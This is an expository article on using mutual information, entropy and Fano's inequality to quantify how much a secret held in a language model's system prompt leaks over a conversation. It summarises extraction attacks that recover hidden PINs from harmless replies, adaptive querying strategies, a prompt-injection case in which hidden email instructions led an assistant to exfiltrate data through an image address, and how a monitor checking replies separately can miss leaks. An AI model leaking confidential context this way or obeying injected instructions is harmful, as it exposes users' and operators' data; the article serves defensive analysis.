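# Mutual information as a measure of how much of a secret a conversation with a model leaks

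## Secrets, transcripts and how information is counted

In information theory, the mathematical study of communication, mutual information measures how much one uncertain thing reveals about another. It is directly useful when a language model holds something that its users should not learn. Suppose a company puts a four-digit PIN into its assistant's system prompt (the text the model receives before the user's first message) and tells the model never to disclose it. A user asks for the PIN, and the model refuses. The user then asks for a poem, a packing list and a random number, and the model supplies all three. The PIN appears in none of the answers, but it was part of the input from which the model computed them, so it may have influenced them.

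Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, set up this situation with eight commercial models and random numbers of up to eight digits. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then trained a second, smaller model to guess the number from replies to harmless requests, and against Claude Opus 4.6 it recovered 82% of the four-digit numbers in full. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models that held a secret word wrote short stories without using it, and a second model tried to name the word from each story. Stories by the larger models contained clues to the word. Under a stronger instruction to avoid every theme associated with the word, the themes missing from a story became the clue instead.

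A filter that searches the output for the secret would have passed all of this text. Mutual information measures how much a reader could infer about the secret from the text, by any method.

### The adversary before and after

The secret, S, is the value the adversary wants to learn, here the PIN. The adversary chooses the queries, reads the answers and tries to infer S. The transcript, X, is the full ordered record of the queries and everything the adversary observes in reply, including refusals. The PIN is fixed, but S is treated as a random variable because the adversary does not know it and can only assign probabilities to the 10,000 candidates. These probabilities are the prior before the conversation and the posterior after it. The prior is 1/10,000 for every candidate if a machine drew the PIN at random, but birth years and 1234 should get higher probabilities if a person chose it.

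How much the adversary knows about the model matters. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, the 1949 paper that treated codebreaking as a problem in information theory, Claude Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the whole system except the key, an assumption he called "pessimistic and hence safe". It is not very pessimistic for a publicly available language model, because anyone can query the same model, write a confidentiality instruction, insert PINs of their own choosing and record how the answers change. Fairoze and colleagues trained their guesser this way, though they needed to know how many digits the PIN had.

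Each answer turns the prior into a posterior by Bayes' rule:

P(s | x) = P(s) × P(x | s) / P(x)

Here P(x | s) is the probability of answer x if the secret is s, and P(x) is the probability of that answer averaged over all the candidates. One question in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) is whether the first digit of a secret code is 5 or higher. Suppose an indirect wording of this question gets the model to answer yes or no, and the answer is right nine times in ten. Under the uniform prior P(yes) is 0.5, so a yes raises the probability of each PIN from 5000 upwards from 0.0001 to 0.0001 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.00018, and lowers that of each PIN below 5000 to 0.00002. The adversary still can't rule out any PIN, but now has nine-to-one odds that the secret is 5000 or higher.

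### Entropy and what remains of it

Putting a number on that shift takes a measure of uncertainty. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set three requirements for one. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. Among equally likely options it should grow with their number. And if a choice breaks down into two successive choices, the uncertainty of the whole should be the weighted sum of the uncertainties of the parts. Only one formula meets all three, up to the choice of unit:

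H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

This is the entropy. Logarithms to base 2 give it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss; natural logarithms give it in nats, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when a single candidate has all the probability. It is largest when all candidates are equally likely, and then it is simply the logarithm of their number. For the uniform PIN,

H(S) = log₂ 10,000 = 13.29 bits,

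or 3.32 bits per digit.

A PIN that a person chose usually has less entropy than one picked uniformly at random. Suppose the adversary spreads a 50% probability evenly over the hundred years from 1920 to 2019, and the other 50% evenly over the remaining 9,900 numbers. By the third requirement, the entropy is 1 bit for the choice of group, plus half of log₂ 100, plus half of log₂ 9,900, which comes to 10.96 bits. The habit of picking years therefore lowers the entropy by 2.33 bits before the conversation begins.

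After the conversation the same formula applies to the posterior. Different transcripts leave different posteriors, so the conditional entropy takes the average over them, weighted by how likely each transcript is:

H(S|X) = Σ P(x) H(S | X = x)

This is the remaining uncertainty. In the example of the nine-in-ten reply, the adversary is still unsure which half of the range holds the PIN (a 90–10 split, worth 0.47 bits) and which of the 5,000 PINs in that half is correct (12.29 bits), for a total of 12.76 bits. A "no" would have left the same amount, so either answer removes 0.53 bits.

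An answer that is right 90% of the time gives less than 0.9 bits of information about a one-bit secret, because the receiver does not know which answers are wrong. Shannon gave the example of a telegraph-like line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles 1% of them. The line transmits 919 bits of information a second, not the 990 left after subtracting the errors. If the line delivered pure coin flips, subtracting the errors would give 500 bits a second, even though the line would transmit no information.

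### Divergence and mutual information

Entropy describes one distribution at a time. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions, P and Q, over the same candidates:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log₂ [P(s) / Q(s)]

The divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. The 2.33 bits above are the divergence of the year-heavy prior from the uniform one. When P is the posterior and Q is the prior, the divergence measures how much a particular answer has changed the adversary's beliefs.

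Take the uniform PIN again and a truthful reply to a narrower question, whether the first digit is 7. A "yes" has probability 0.1 and leaves 1,000 candidates, each now ten times as likely as before, so the divergence is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. A "no" has probability 0.9, leaves 9,000 candidates and is worth only log₂ (10/9) = 0.15 bits. The average, 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, is 0.47 bits. That average is the mutual information between the PIN and the answer. The more usual definition is the fall in entropy:

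I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X)

and it gives the same result, since 13.29 − 12.82 = 0.47. Alvim (2011), in *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding*, a thesis on measuring leaks from computer systems, states the link in another form: mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of secret and observation and the distribution the pair would have if they were independent. It is never negative and never exceeds H(S). It is also symmetric, so that I(S;X) = H(X) − H(X|S), the variability of the answers less whatever part of it has nothing to do with the secret. A model that writes a wildly different poem each time has a large H(X), but if the variety is the same for every PIN, the poems leak nothing.

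The divergence and the fall in entropy are equal for every answer if the prior is uniform and answers only rule out candidates. In general, they are equal only on average. Suppose the adversary with the year-heavy prior learns that the PIN is not one of the hundred years. Its entropy rises from 10.96 bits to 13.27, because the favoured candidates are gone and the 9,900 that remain are equally likely. The adversary has still learned something, and the divergence is 1 bit. If the PIN had been a year, the entropy would have fallen to 6.64 bits. The mean entropy over the two outcomes is 9.96 bits, which is 1 bit below the starting value. A single answer can therefore make an adversary less certain, but answers cannot do so on average.

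### Answers as a channel

All these calculations drew on the same ingredient, the probability of each answer for each possible secret. A table of those probabilities, with a row for every secret and a column for every answer, is what information theory calls a channel. For the nine-in-ten reply to the question about 5 or higher, the table has 10,000 rows but only two different kinds:

| PIN in the system prompt | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" |
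|---|---|---|
| 0000 to 4999 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5000 to 9999 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If every row were the same, the posterior would equal the prior whatever the answer, and the mutual information would be zero. Shannon called this condition perfect secrecy. A refusal meets it if the model uses the same words, or the same distribution of wordings, whatever the PIN. When the model writes free text, the table needs a column for every possible reply, which is too many to write out, but the definitions stay the same.

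The capacity of a channel is the most information one use of it can carry, which is the largest value of I(S;X) over all priors. For the table above it is 0.53 bits, since the uniform prior splits the PINs evenly between the two kinds of row. The truthful reply about whether the first digit is 7 leaks 0.47 bits about a uniform PIN, but its capacity is 1 bit, which it reaches when the adversary's prior gives 7 a probability of one half. Leakage depends on the prior as well as the table, while capacity depends only on the table and is an upper limit on leakage for any prior.

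Engineers usually treat capacity as a target, because Shannon proved that a sender who encodes messages suitably can transmit at any rate below it with as few errors as desired. Nobody encodes a PIN in a system prompt to help an adversary recover it, so the adversary is not guaranteed to get near capacity. However, each new query selects a new table, and an adversary who can choose among tables will prefer the ones that reveal more. The next section defines mutual information for such adaptive conversations.

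### From ciphers to conversations

Tracking an eavesdropper's uncertainty is as old as information theory. Shannon's 1949 paper on secrecy systems began as a classified report of September 1945, according to History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. Shannon called the conditional entropy of the key, or of the message, given the ciphertext its equivocation. He proved that the equivocation of the key never increases as more ciphertext is intercepted. His worked example was a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter of a message by the same secret number of places. Converted into bits, the uncertainty for one sample message was 4.13 after one intercepted letter, 3.22 after two, 2.00 after three and 0.95 after four. After five letters, only one reading was left. An adversary who collects answers from a chatbot is in much the same position as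 one who intercepts ciphertext, but the chatbot's adversary can also ask for more.

Computer scientists later applied mutual information to programs as well as ciphers, in a field now called quantitative information flow. The strict standard for programs is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what outsiders see. A login screen cannot meet this standard, because even a rejected guess rules out one possible password. One guess at a random four-digit PIN reveals about 0.0015 bits on average. Few people would call that a flaw, and measuring leaks in bits can distinguish it from a serious one.

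Alvim credits Denning with one of the first attempts, in 1982, to measure a program's leakage as a fall in conditional entropy. Millen connected noninterference to mutual information in 1987. Twenty years later, Clark, Hunt and Malacaria pointed out that Denning's formula ignored what the observer had seen at earlier steps. They corrected it by conditioning on those observations, which matters in any dialogue. Smith objected that an average can make a rare but total disclosure look harmless, an objection discussed in a later section. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, extended channels to systems in which the observer also makes choices over successive rounds.

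Two papers from 2025 applied these ideas to language models. Balashov and colleagues treat the confidential item as S and the whole sequence of queries and replies as X, and they count an attack as successful when H(S|X) is close to zero. For simplicity, they assume that the secret, the query and the history determine each reply exactly. Deployed models usually sample their replies at random, so describing them requires the table of probabilities instead. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) defines the bits leaked by a single query as the mutual information between the observable signal and a target property, which can be as simple as whether an attack has succeeded, and studies how many queries an attacker then needs. Its analysis assumes that each query yields a fresh, independent pair of signal and target. A PIN that stays the same throughout a conversation breaks that assumption, since the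 second answer may only repeat what the first revealed.

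## What the mutual information of a whole transcript measures

In a conversation of T rounds, the transcript is the sequence

X = (Q₁, O₁, Q₂, O₂, …)

with one query Qₜ and one observation Oₜ for each round t from 1 to T. Oₜ is everything the adversary observes in reply to Qₜ. The transcript leakage is the mutual information between the secret and this whole sequence:

I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X)

The formula treats the whole conversation as one observation. If the transcript leaves no doubt about the PIN, the leak is 13.29 bits, whether the model revealed the PIN in a single answer or the adversary pieced it together from forty poems.

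Balashov and colleagues state this definition for language models and illustrate it with a nine-digit project code, which has 29.9 bits of entropy if every digit is random. Their paper is useful here for its definitions, but not as evidence of how much real assistants leak, because they simulate their attacks on a hypothetical company's assistant and label their curve of leakage per query illustrative. The curve's units also need care, because Balashov and colleagues equate losing half of the secret in ten queries with about 0.05 bits per query, which is right only if the whole secret is a single bit.

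### What has to be fixed first

A model's leakage in bits is defined only once someone specifies the adversary's prior and strategy, the model's random behaviour and the contents of Oₜ. Changing any of these can change the number.

The measured leakage depends on the attacker's prior. In the scenario that Balashov and colleagues describe, the attacker first asks whether the project code has nine digits, and the model confirms it. They correctly count this as leaking nothing, because their attacker's prior already rules out every other length. If the attacker had thought eight and nine digits equally likely, the same "yes" would have leaked 1 bit. The leakage also depends on the choice of S. Fairoze and colleagues define their general attack as guessing a yes-or-no property of the hidden context, such as whether a user's stored memories mention a certain health condition. If both answers were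 equally likely beforehand, a transcript that settles the question leaks 1 bit, which is all of this secret but would be less than a thirteenth of a random four-digit PIN.

A strategy is a rule that chooses each query, or ends the conversation, based on what the adversary has observed so far. In *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, Boreale and Pampaloni (2015) show how a prior and a strategy determine the joint distribution of secrets and transcripts for a given system. Mutual information is computed from this distribution, so it is undefined without a strategy. Boreale and Pampaloni define the worst case for a given prior as the largest leakage over all strategies. Letting a strategy run longer never lowers its leakage.

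Measuring leakage with a particular strategy therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case. The gap between the two can be hard to estimate, because a more elaborate strategy does not always recover more. Fairoze and colleagues compared fixed prompts with prompts adapted to the digits recovered so far. Adapting the prompts raised the share of four-digit numbers recovered in full from 44% to 82% against Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it from 44% to 23% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

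The model's side of the calculation is the probability of each reply given the secret, the history and the current query. These probabilities depend on the model, the system prompt and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. They also depend on whether the queries share a conversation. In their experiments, Fairoze and colleagues sample each reply afresh from the prompt and the hidden context. Boreale and Pampaloni likewise assume a stateless system, in which earlier answers don't affect later ones. In an ordinary chat, however, the model's earlier answers are part of the input for its next one.

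Finally, there is the question of what the adversary observes. Fairoze and colleagues list several things besides the meaning of the text that can vary with a secret: patterns in the choice of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the length of the reply, its formatting and its style. Some adversaries also see token probabilities, which are the numbers from which the model draws each next token, or the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Reply times count as well if the adversary can measure them. Adding an observation Z to the transcript can never reduce the leakage, because

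I(S;X,Z) = I(S;X) + I(S;Z|X)

and the last term is never negative. Fairoze and colleagues gave their adversary sampled text only, so they describe their results as a lower limit on what an adversary with access to the model's internals could extract.

Discarding observations can make the measured leakage too low. If Oₜ recorded only whether the stories in *Can You Keep a Secret?* contain the secret word, it would always be "no" and the measured leakage would be exactly zero, even though one model described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant" when the word was "violin".

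Refusals belong in Oₜ too. Suppose the adversary asks whether the first digit of a random PIN is 7, and the model truthfully says no when the digit isn't 7 and refuses when it is. The refusal then means yes, and the exchange leaks 0.47 bits, the same amount as a truthful yes or no. Balashov and colleagues point out that the wording of a reply, such as "I cannot provide that information" or "I'm sorry, I don't know", may also reveal to an attacker whether the model has the information at all.

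Sometimes the adversary does not see the chat. Balashov and colleagues describe EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to put confidential data in the web address of an image. The victim's browser then requested the image, which sent the data to the attacker's server. For this adversary, Oₜ is the request that reaches the server. Agents also send messages to other programs, and these can leak more than the visible answer, as a later section explains.

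### The chain rule for adaptive queries

The definition gives one total for the conversation. To see how the total builds up, start with two pieces of evidence, A and B. Subtracting and adding H(S|A) splits the fall in entropy into two steps:

H(S) − H(S|A,B) = [H(S) − H(S|A)] + [H(S|A) − H(S|A,B)]

The first bracket is I(S;A). The second is I(S;B|A), the information B adds about S for someone who already knows A. This decomposition is the chain rule.

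A transcript is a longer list of evidence, so the same step applies to every item in order. Write Xₜ₋₁ for the transcript up to the end of round t − 1. Round t adds a query and then an answer:

I(S;X) = Σₜ [ I(S;Qₜ | Xₜ₋₁) + I(S;Oₜ | Xₜ₋₁, Qₜ) ]

The query terms are all zero. An adversary who doesn't know the secret can choose Qₜ only by looking at the history and perhaps tossing a coin. For a given history, each query is therefore equally likely whatever the secret is:

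P(qₜ | xₜ₋₁, s) = P(qₜ | xₜ₋₁)

Writing down the next question teaches the adversary nothing new about S. In Bayes' rule these factors appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, which leaves only the probabilities of the answers. What remains of the sum is

I(S;X) = Σₜ I(S;Oₜ | Xₜ₋₁, Qₜ)

Each term is the per-query leakage, the information that one answer adds given the history and the question. If each answer adds at most b bits, the total over T queries is at most bT bits. A later section uses this bound to work out how many queries an extraction needs.

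Suppose the secret is one of four equally likely project names, A, B, C and D, so H(S) is 2 bits. The adversary first asks whether the name is either A or B. If the model says yes, the adversary asks "Is it A?", and if it says no, the adversary asks "Is it C?" If the model answers truthfully, each answer adds 1 bit and the adversary learns the name after two questions.

The second question depends on the first answer, so it carries information about the secret. A bystander who saw only the questions could learn 1 bit from the second one: whether the name is in the first pair or the second. The adversary already had that bit from the first answer, so the query term, which is conditional on the history, is zero. It would stop being zero if the questions came from someone who knew the secret. For instance, an adversary who got hold of an employee's chat log could learn things from the employee's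 questions that the model's answers did not reveal.

Balashov and colleagues write the sum with terms I(S;Oₜ | O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁), leaving out the queries. This makes no difference if the strategy is deterministic, since anyone who knows the strategy can reconstruct each query from the earlier answers. With a randomised strategy it can matter a lot. Suppose the adversary tosses a coin to decide between "Is the first digit odd?" and "Is the first digit even?", and the model answers truthfully. Someone who sees only the answer "yes" learns nothing about a random PIN, but the adversary learns 1 bit because they know the question. Boreale and Pampaloni avoid this problem by treating each query as part of the observation it produces.

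Randomising does not help the adversary. Mestel shows that a player can make all the coin tosses before the interaction begins, which turns a randomised strategy into a random choice among deterministic ones. The leakage is then an average over those deterministic strategies, and at least one of them gives at least that much leakage. Boreale and Pampaloni reach the same conclusion from game theory. Players randomise to keep an opponent guessing, but this adversary has no opponent, only a mechanism with fixed probabilities.

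### Why single-answer leakages do not add up

Each term in the chain rule is conditional on what came before, so we cannot measure each answer separately and add up the results.

Adding up what each answer leaks on its own can overstate the total, most plainly when an answer is repeated. If the model truthfully says that the first digit of a random PIN is 5 or higher, that answer leaks 1 bit. If the adversary asks again and gets the same reply, that reply also counts as 1 bit on its own, so the sum is 2 bits. The two replies together leak only 1 bit, because the second adds no new information.

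Two noisy answers to the same question leak information that only partly overlaps. Suppose the adversary asks the question in two separate sessions, and each reply, as in the earlier example, is right nine times in ten and leaks 0.53 bits, with independent errors. The two replies agree 82% of the time, and the odds are then 81 to 1 that they are right. The other 18% of the time they disagree, and the adversary learns nothing. The pair leaks 0.74 bits on average, so the second reply adds 0.21. Adding the separate figures gives 1.06 bits, which is more than the 1 bit that the answer to a yes-or-no question can contain. If the model instead saw its first reply in the conversation and copied it, the second would add nothing.

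Adding can also give too little. Let the secret S be a single random bit, and let R be another random bit that has nothing to do with it. The first answer reveals R. The second reveals S XOR R, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. There are four equally likely cases:

| Secret S | Random bit R | First answer (R) | Second answer (S XOR R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
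| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever the secret is, each answer on its own is a coin toss, so it leaks 0 bits. Together the answers determine S, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. By the chain rule, the first answer adds 0 bits and the second adds 1. However good a monitor is, it would find nothing wrong with either reply if it examined them separately.

The trick works because both answers depend on the same R. If the adversary fixes its queries in advance and each answer depends only on the secret, its own query and fresh randomness, the answers can repeat information about the secret, but their total leakage cannot exceed the sum of their separate leakages. These conditions reasonably describe separate sessions, but not a single conversation, where the model can base a later answer on an earlier random choice.

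Even in separate sessions, the sum stops being an upper limit once the adversary adapts. In the example of the four project names, "Is it A?" and "Is it C?" each leak only 0.81 bits as opening questions, because the answer is no three times out of four. Adding 0.81 to the 1 bit from the strategy's first question gives 1.81 bits, but the strategy extracts 2, because the adversary uses the first answer to choose a follow-up that splits the remaining candidates evenly.

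The XOR pair also shows that an adversary can learn less by always choosing the query with the largest immediate gain. Balashov and colleagues describe the optimal attacker as one who picks, at each turn, the query with the largest expected gain from the next answer. Suppose a third query reveals 0.1 bits about S. An attacker with two queries who follows this rule starts with the third query, because either half of the XOR pair alone reveals nothing, and ends with at most 0.2 bits. An attacker who looks one step ahead asks both halves of the pair and gets the whole bit. Boreale and Pampaloni compute the best strategy of a given length with a Bellman equation, in which the value of a query includes both what it reveals now and what the best continuation could reveal later.

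Balashov and colleagues assume that replies involve no chance. If the adversary's strategy is also deterministic, whatever the adversary could not predict about the answers must come from the secret, so the leakage equals the entropy of the answers. They add that one can extend the analysis to random replies by taking an expectation over the model's randomness, but the result depends on what is averaged. The reply S XOR R by itself leaks 1 bit to an adversary who knows R, whether R is 0 or 1, so averaging the leakage over the values of R gives 1 bit. An adversary who does not know R learns nothing about S from that reply. For an ordinary chatbot user, the right procedure is to average the probabilities of the replies first and then compute the mutual information. Averaging the leakage instead gives the amount leaked to someone who can also see the model's random number generator, which is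 an upper limit and may be far too high.

### Secrets that change during the conversation

So far we have assumed that the secret is fixed before the first query, but some secrets arise during the conversation. An assistant may read new emails while the adversary is talking to it, or a user may reveal a little more after each reply. The secret is then a sequence S₁, S₂, …, whose later parts may depend on earlier outputs.

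Alvim illustrates the problem with the example of an online shop that publicly offers either a cheap or an expensive product. One of two customers, one poor and one rich, buys it, and the buyer's identity is the secret. Suppose the two offers are equally likely and the poor customer buys the cheap product with probability 2/3 and the expensive one with probability 1/3. If the buyer was poor, the probability that the offer was cheap is 2/3. If the poor customer's chance of buying the expensive product drops to 1/6, that probability rises to 4/5. The table of probabilities from secrets to observations has changed even though the shop's behaviour has not. A channel is supposed to stay the same whatever the prior on its inputs, so this table is not a channel, and its capacity has no meaning as a worst case.

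The remedy that Alvim adopts is directed information. As Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, recount, James Massey gave it its present form in 1990, building on work from the 1960s in which Hans Marko analysed two-way communication as a dialogue. Leaving the queries out of the notation, it is

I(S→O) = Σₜ I(S₁, …, Sₜ ; Oₜ | O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁)

The chain rule for ordinary mutual information gives the same sum with the entire sequence of secrets in place of S₁, …, Sₜ. Directed information leaves out the secrets that do not exist yet when the output appears. It is never larger than the mutual information, and the difference is the flow in the other direction, from earlier outputs to later secrets:

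I(S;O) = I(S→O) + Σₜ I(O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁ ; Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

If an assistant suggests a random password and the user adopts it, an adversary who saw the suggestion knows the password, so the mutual information between outputs and secrets is the full entropy of the password. The directed information from secret to output is zero, because the password was not yet a secret when the assistant produced it. Tsur and colleagues give an abstract version with n rounds, in which each output equals the next round's random bit. The mutual information is n − 1 bits, all of it directed from outputs to secrets.

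Alvim also analyzes an auction with two bidders and two rounds, in which the seller raises the price by 100 or 200 euros after each bid. The price rises are public, but the bidders' identities are secret. In the honest version, the seller doesn't know who has bid, but the bidders react to the price. The mutual information is 0.90 bits, of which only 0.16 is directed information from bidders to prices, and this arises because the protocol has to announce when nobody bids. In a corrupt version, the seller knows who the bidders are and sets the price rises to help a friend. The mutual information falls to 0.67 bits while the directed information rises to 0.34, so only directed information ranks the corrupt auction as worse. A few of the probabilities printed for the corrupt auction do not add up to 1, so its exact figures are doubtful, but rescaling the probabilities does not change either ranking.

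*More Interactions Make Communications More Efficient* (2026), which studies devices that exchange messages to complete a task, also makes the criticism that mutual information includes non-causal dependence and can overstate the flow of information. The paper warns that counting only what each output reveals about the input of the same round can understate the flow, because it misses delayed effects, such as a detail from a user's first message that appears in the model's fifth reply.

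Whether directed information is the better measure depends on the question. It measures how much the system passed on, which is what an engineer looking for a fault needs to know. But the user with the suggested password cares that the adversary knows the password, whichever way the information flowed. Alvim assumes that the adversary already knows how people react to outputs, and so does not count this as leakage, but accepts that one could drop the assumption. Alvim also suggests that if an adversary deliberately uses the outputs to influence later secrets, the backward flow could measure the attack's success.

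For a PIN that stays in the system prompt, mutual information and directed information are equal. S₁, S₂ and all the rest are the same number, so once S₁ is given, earlier outputs add no information about any later Sₜ, and the backward flow is zero. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025), which applies directed information to language models, states the general condition that the two measures are equal exactly when there is no feedback, meaning that outputs do not influence the secret. An adversary who adapts every query to the previous answer creates no feedback, because the PIN does not change.

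## How much uncertainty about the secret remains

The remaining uncertainty, H(S|X), is an average over possible transcripts, but the adversary sees only one. The entropy given that transcript, H(S | X = x), can be far from the average.

### One transcript and the average

In the birth-year example, one answer raised the entropy above its starting value. A more lopsided prior makes the effect much larger. Suppose the adversary gives a 90% probability to one candidate, perhaps because a colleague of the victim named it, and spreads the other 10% evenly over 1,000 alternatives. The entropy is then 1.47 bits, the sum of 0.47 bits for whether the favourite is right and a tenth of log₂ 1,000 for which alternative is right if it isn't.

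The adversary now asks whether the favourite is right and gets a truthful answer. A "yes" removes all uncertainty, but a "no" leaves 1,000 equally likely candidates and raises the entropy from 1.47 bits to 9.97. Since "no" has a probability of 0.1, the average entropy after the answer is 1.00 bits, so the question leaks 0.47 bits on average.

Average uncertainty cannot rise, because entropy is concave and the posteriors, weighted by the probability of each answer, add up to the prior. Concavity means that a mixture of distributions is at least as uncertain as its parts are on average, since someone facing the mixture also doesn't know which part applies. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that no strategy can raise average uncertainty under any continuous, concave measure. Their examples include the error probability of the best guess and the expected number of guesses, so a conversation cannot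 raise either on average.

How much an attacker learns from a single answer also depends on whether the prior was accurate. In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider describe an attacker who thinks a password is A with probability 98%, and B or C with probability 1% each. The real password is C. When the login screen rejects A, the attacker's entropy rises from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, even though the attacker now gives the real password a 50% chance instead of 1%. Clarkson and colleagues therefore measure accuracy, using the divergence between the attacker's belief and the truth. The rejection brings the belief log₂ (0.5/0.01) = 5.64 bits closer to the truth. If the password had been A, confirming it would have brought the belief only 0.03 bits closer.

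If the attacker's 98% confidence is well calibrated, the average gain in accuracy is 0.14 bits, which equals the mutual information. If the tip came from an unreliable source, the gain and the mutual information can differ. A low H(S|X) computed from a bad prior may mean that the attacker is sure of the wrong answer.

Mestel points out that an average suits Shannon's problem, in which a sender uses a channel many times, but is less suitable when the adversary sees one output or a few. A company that puts a fresh PIN in each of a million conversations can expect the total leakage to be close to a million times the average, but for the owner of one PIN, the leakage may be very different from the average.

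### From bits to the chance of a correct guess

The guessing probability is the chance that the adversary's single best guess after the conversation is right. The best guess is the candidate with the highest posterior probability, so the guessing probability is

V = Σ P(x) maxₛ P(s | x)

The guessing probability is an average over transcripts, like H(S|X), but it is quite a different quantity. In the example of the 90% favourite, the question leaks 0.47 bits, almost a third of the adversary's uncertainty, but raises the guessing probability only from 90% to 90.01%. The adversary would have guessed the favourite anyway, and after a "no" has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly.

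Still, the remaining uncertainty sets a floor under the guessing probability:

V ≥ 2^(−H(S|X))

The proof takes two steps. The first considers a fixed transcript x. Let m be the probability of the most likely candidate given x. The entropy H(S | X = x) is the average of log₂ (1/P(s|x)) over the candidates. No candidate has probability greater than m, so every term, and therefore the average, is at least log₂ (1/m). Rearranging gives m ≥ 2^(−H(S | X = x)).

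The function 2^(−z) is convex (its graph curves upwards), so by Jensen's inequality its average over transcripts is at least its value at the average z. Hence V, the average of m, is at least 2^(−H(S|X)). For example, if 3 bits of uncertainty remain, the best guess is right at least one time in eight.

Santhi and Vardy's *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* derives the same bound with a longer proof, which uses the sum of the squared posterior probabilities, and compares it with two older results. Rényi showed in 1966 that the error probability, 1 − V, is at most H(S|X), and Hellman and Raviv halved this limit in 1970. With 100 equally likely candidates left, Hellman and Raviv's limit is 3.32, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1, whereas Santhi and Vardy's bound gives the exact error probability of 99%. When less than 1 bit of entropy remains, Hellman and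 Raviv's limit is tighter. With 0.1 bits left, it guarantees that the best guess is right at least 95% of the time, compared with 93.3% for Santhi and Vardy's bound.

### Fano's inequality

A defender needs a limit in the other direction, on how often the adversary can be right. The standard one is Fano's inequality, which Fano proposed in 1952 and formally published in 1961, according to *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012). Let M be the number of possible secrets and e the probability that the adversary's guess is wrong. Then

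H(S|X) ≤ h(e) + e log₂ (M − 1)

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability e.

To see why, imagine that the adversary writes down a guess and an informant then fills in whatever the adversary still doesn't know. The informant first tells the adversary whether the guess is right, which is worth at most h(e) bits. If it is right, there is nothing to add. If it is wrong, which happens with probability e, the secret is one of the other M − 1 candidates, and naming it takes at most log₂ (M − 1) bits. The proof in *Quantum information theory* formalises this with an extra variable E, equal to 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right. The transcript and the secret together determine E, so the chain rule gives

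H(S|X) = H(E|X) + H(S|E,X)

and the two terms on the right are at most h(e) and e log₂ (M − 1).

A large remaining uncertainty therefore forces a large error for every method of guessing, including methods nobody has thought of yet, because the argument doesn't depend on how the adversary picks the guess.

*Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) states Fano's inequality as an exact maximum, so nobody can improve it without knowing more than e and M. The maximum occurs when, after every transcript, one candidate has probability 1 − e and the others share the remaining e equally.

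For a uniform secret there is a simpler version, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, use to prove that certain estimation problems need a minimum amount of data. In bits, it is

e ≥ 1 − (I(S;X) + 1) / log₂ M

The extra 1 replaces h(e), which is never more than one bit. Scarlett and Cevher give the intuition that the error can be small only if the information revealed is close to the prior uncertainty. The simple version is convenient but crude for small secrets. If a transcript leaks nothing about a random PIN, the simple version caps the adversary's success at 7.5%, while the full inequality gives the true figure of 0.01%. For a yes-or-no secret, the simple version gives no limit at all. The full one reduces to H(S|X) ≤ h(e), which holds with equality in the earlier example of a reply that is right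 nine times in ten, where 0.47 bits remain and h(0.1) is 0.47.

Between them, the floor and Fano's inequality give a range for the guessing probability. For the 10,000 possible PINs the range is as follows, using Hellman and Raviv's floor in the last row:

| Remaining uncertainty | Best guess is right at least | Best guess is right at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 31.5% |
| 6.64 bits | 1% | 57.4% |
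| 3.32 bits | 10% | 80.4% |
| 1 bit | 50% | 94.7% |
| 0.1 bits | 95% | 99.6% |

The range is narrow when almost nothing remains and very wide in the middle.

### Three ways to leak half a PIN

In the row for 6.64 bits, a conversation leaks half of the 13.29 bits in a random PIN. Very different models could leak this amount.

Suppose one model always reveals only the first two digits. Every transcript leaves 100 equally likely candidates, so 6.64 bits remain and the adversary guesses right 1% of the time. That is the lowest success rate possible for this amount of leakage.

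Suppose another model reveals the whole PIN in half of its conversations, chosen by a coin toss, and in the other half refuses in words that do not depend on the PIN. The remaining entropy is 0 bits after the PIN is revealed and 13.29 bits after a refusal. The average is again 6.64 bits, although no single transcript leaves close to that amount. The adversary now guesses the PIN correctly 50.005% of the time, including lucky guesses after a refusal.

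Fano's inequality caps the adversary's chance of guessing the PIN in one try at 57.4%. The adversary can reach this cap against an unreliable model that always states a PIN, which is correct 57.4% of the time and otherwise a random wrong number. One guess succeeds slightly more often against this model than against the one that refuses half the time, but only the refusing model lets the adversary know when the attack has worked.

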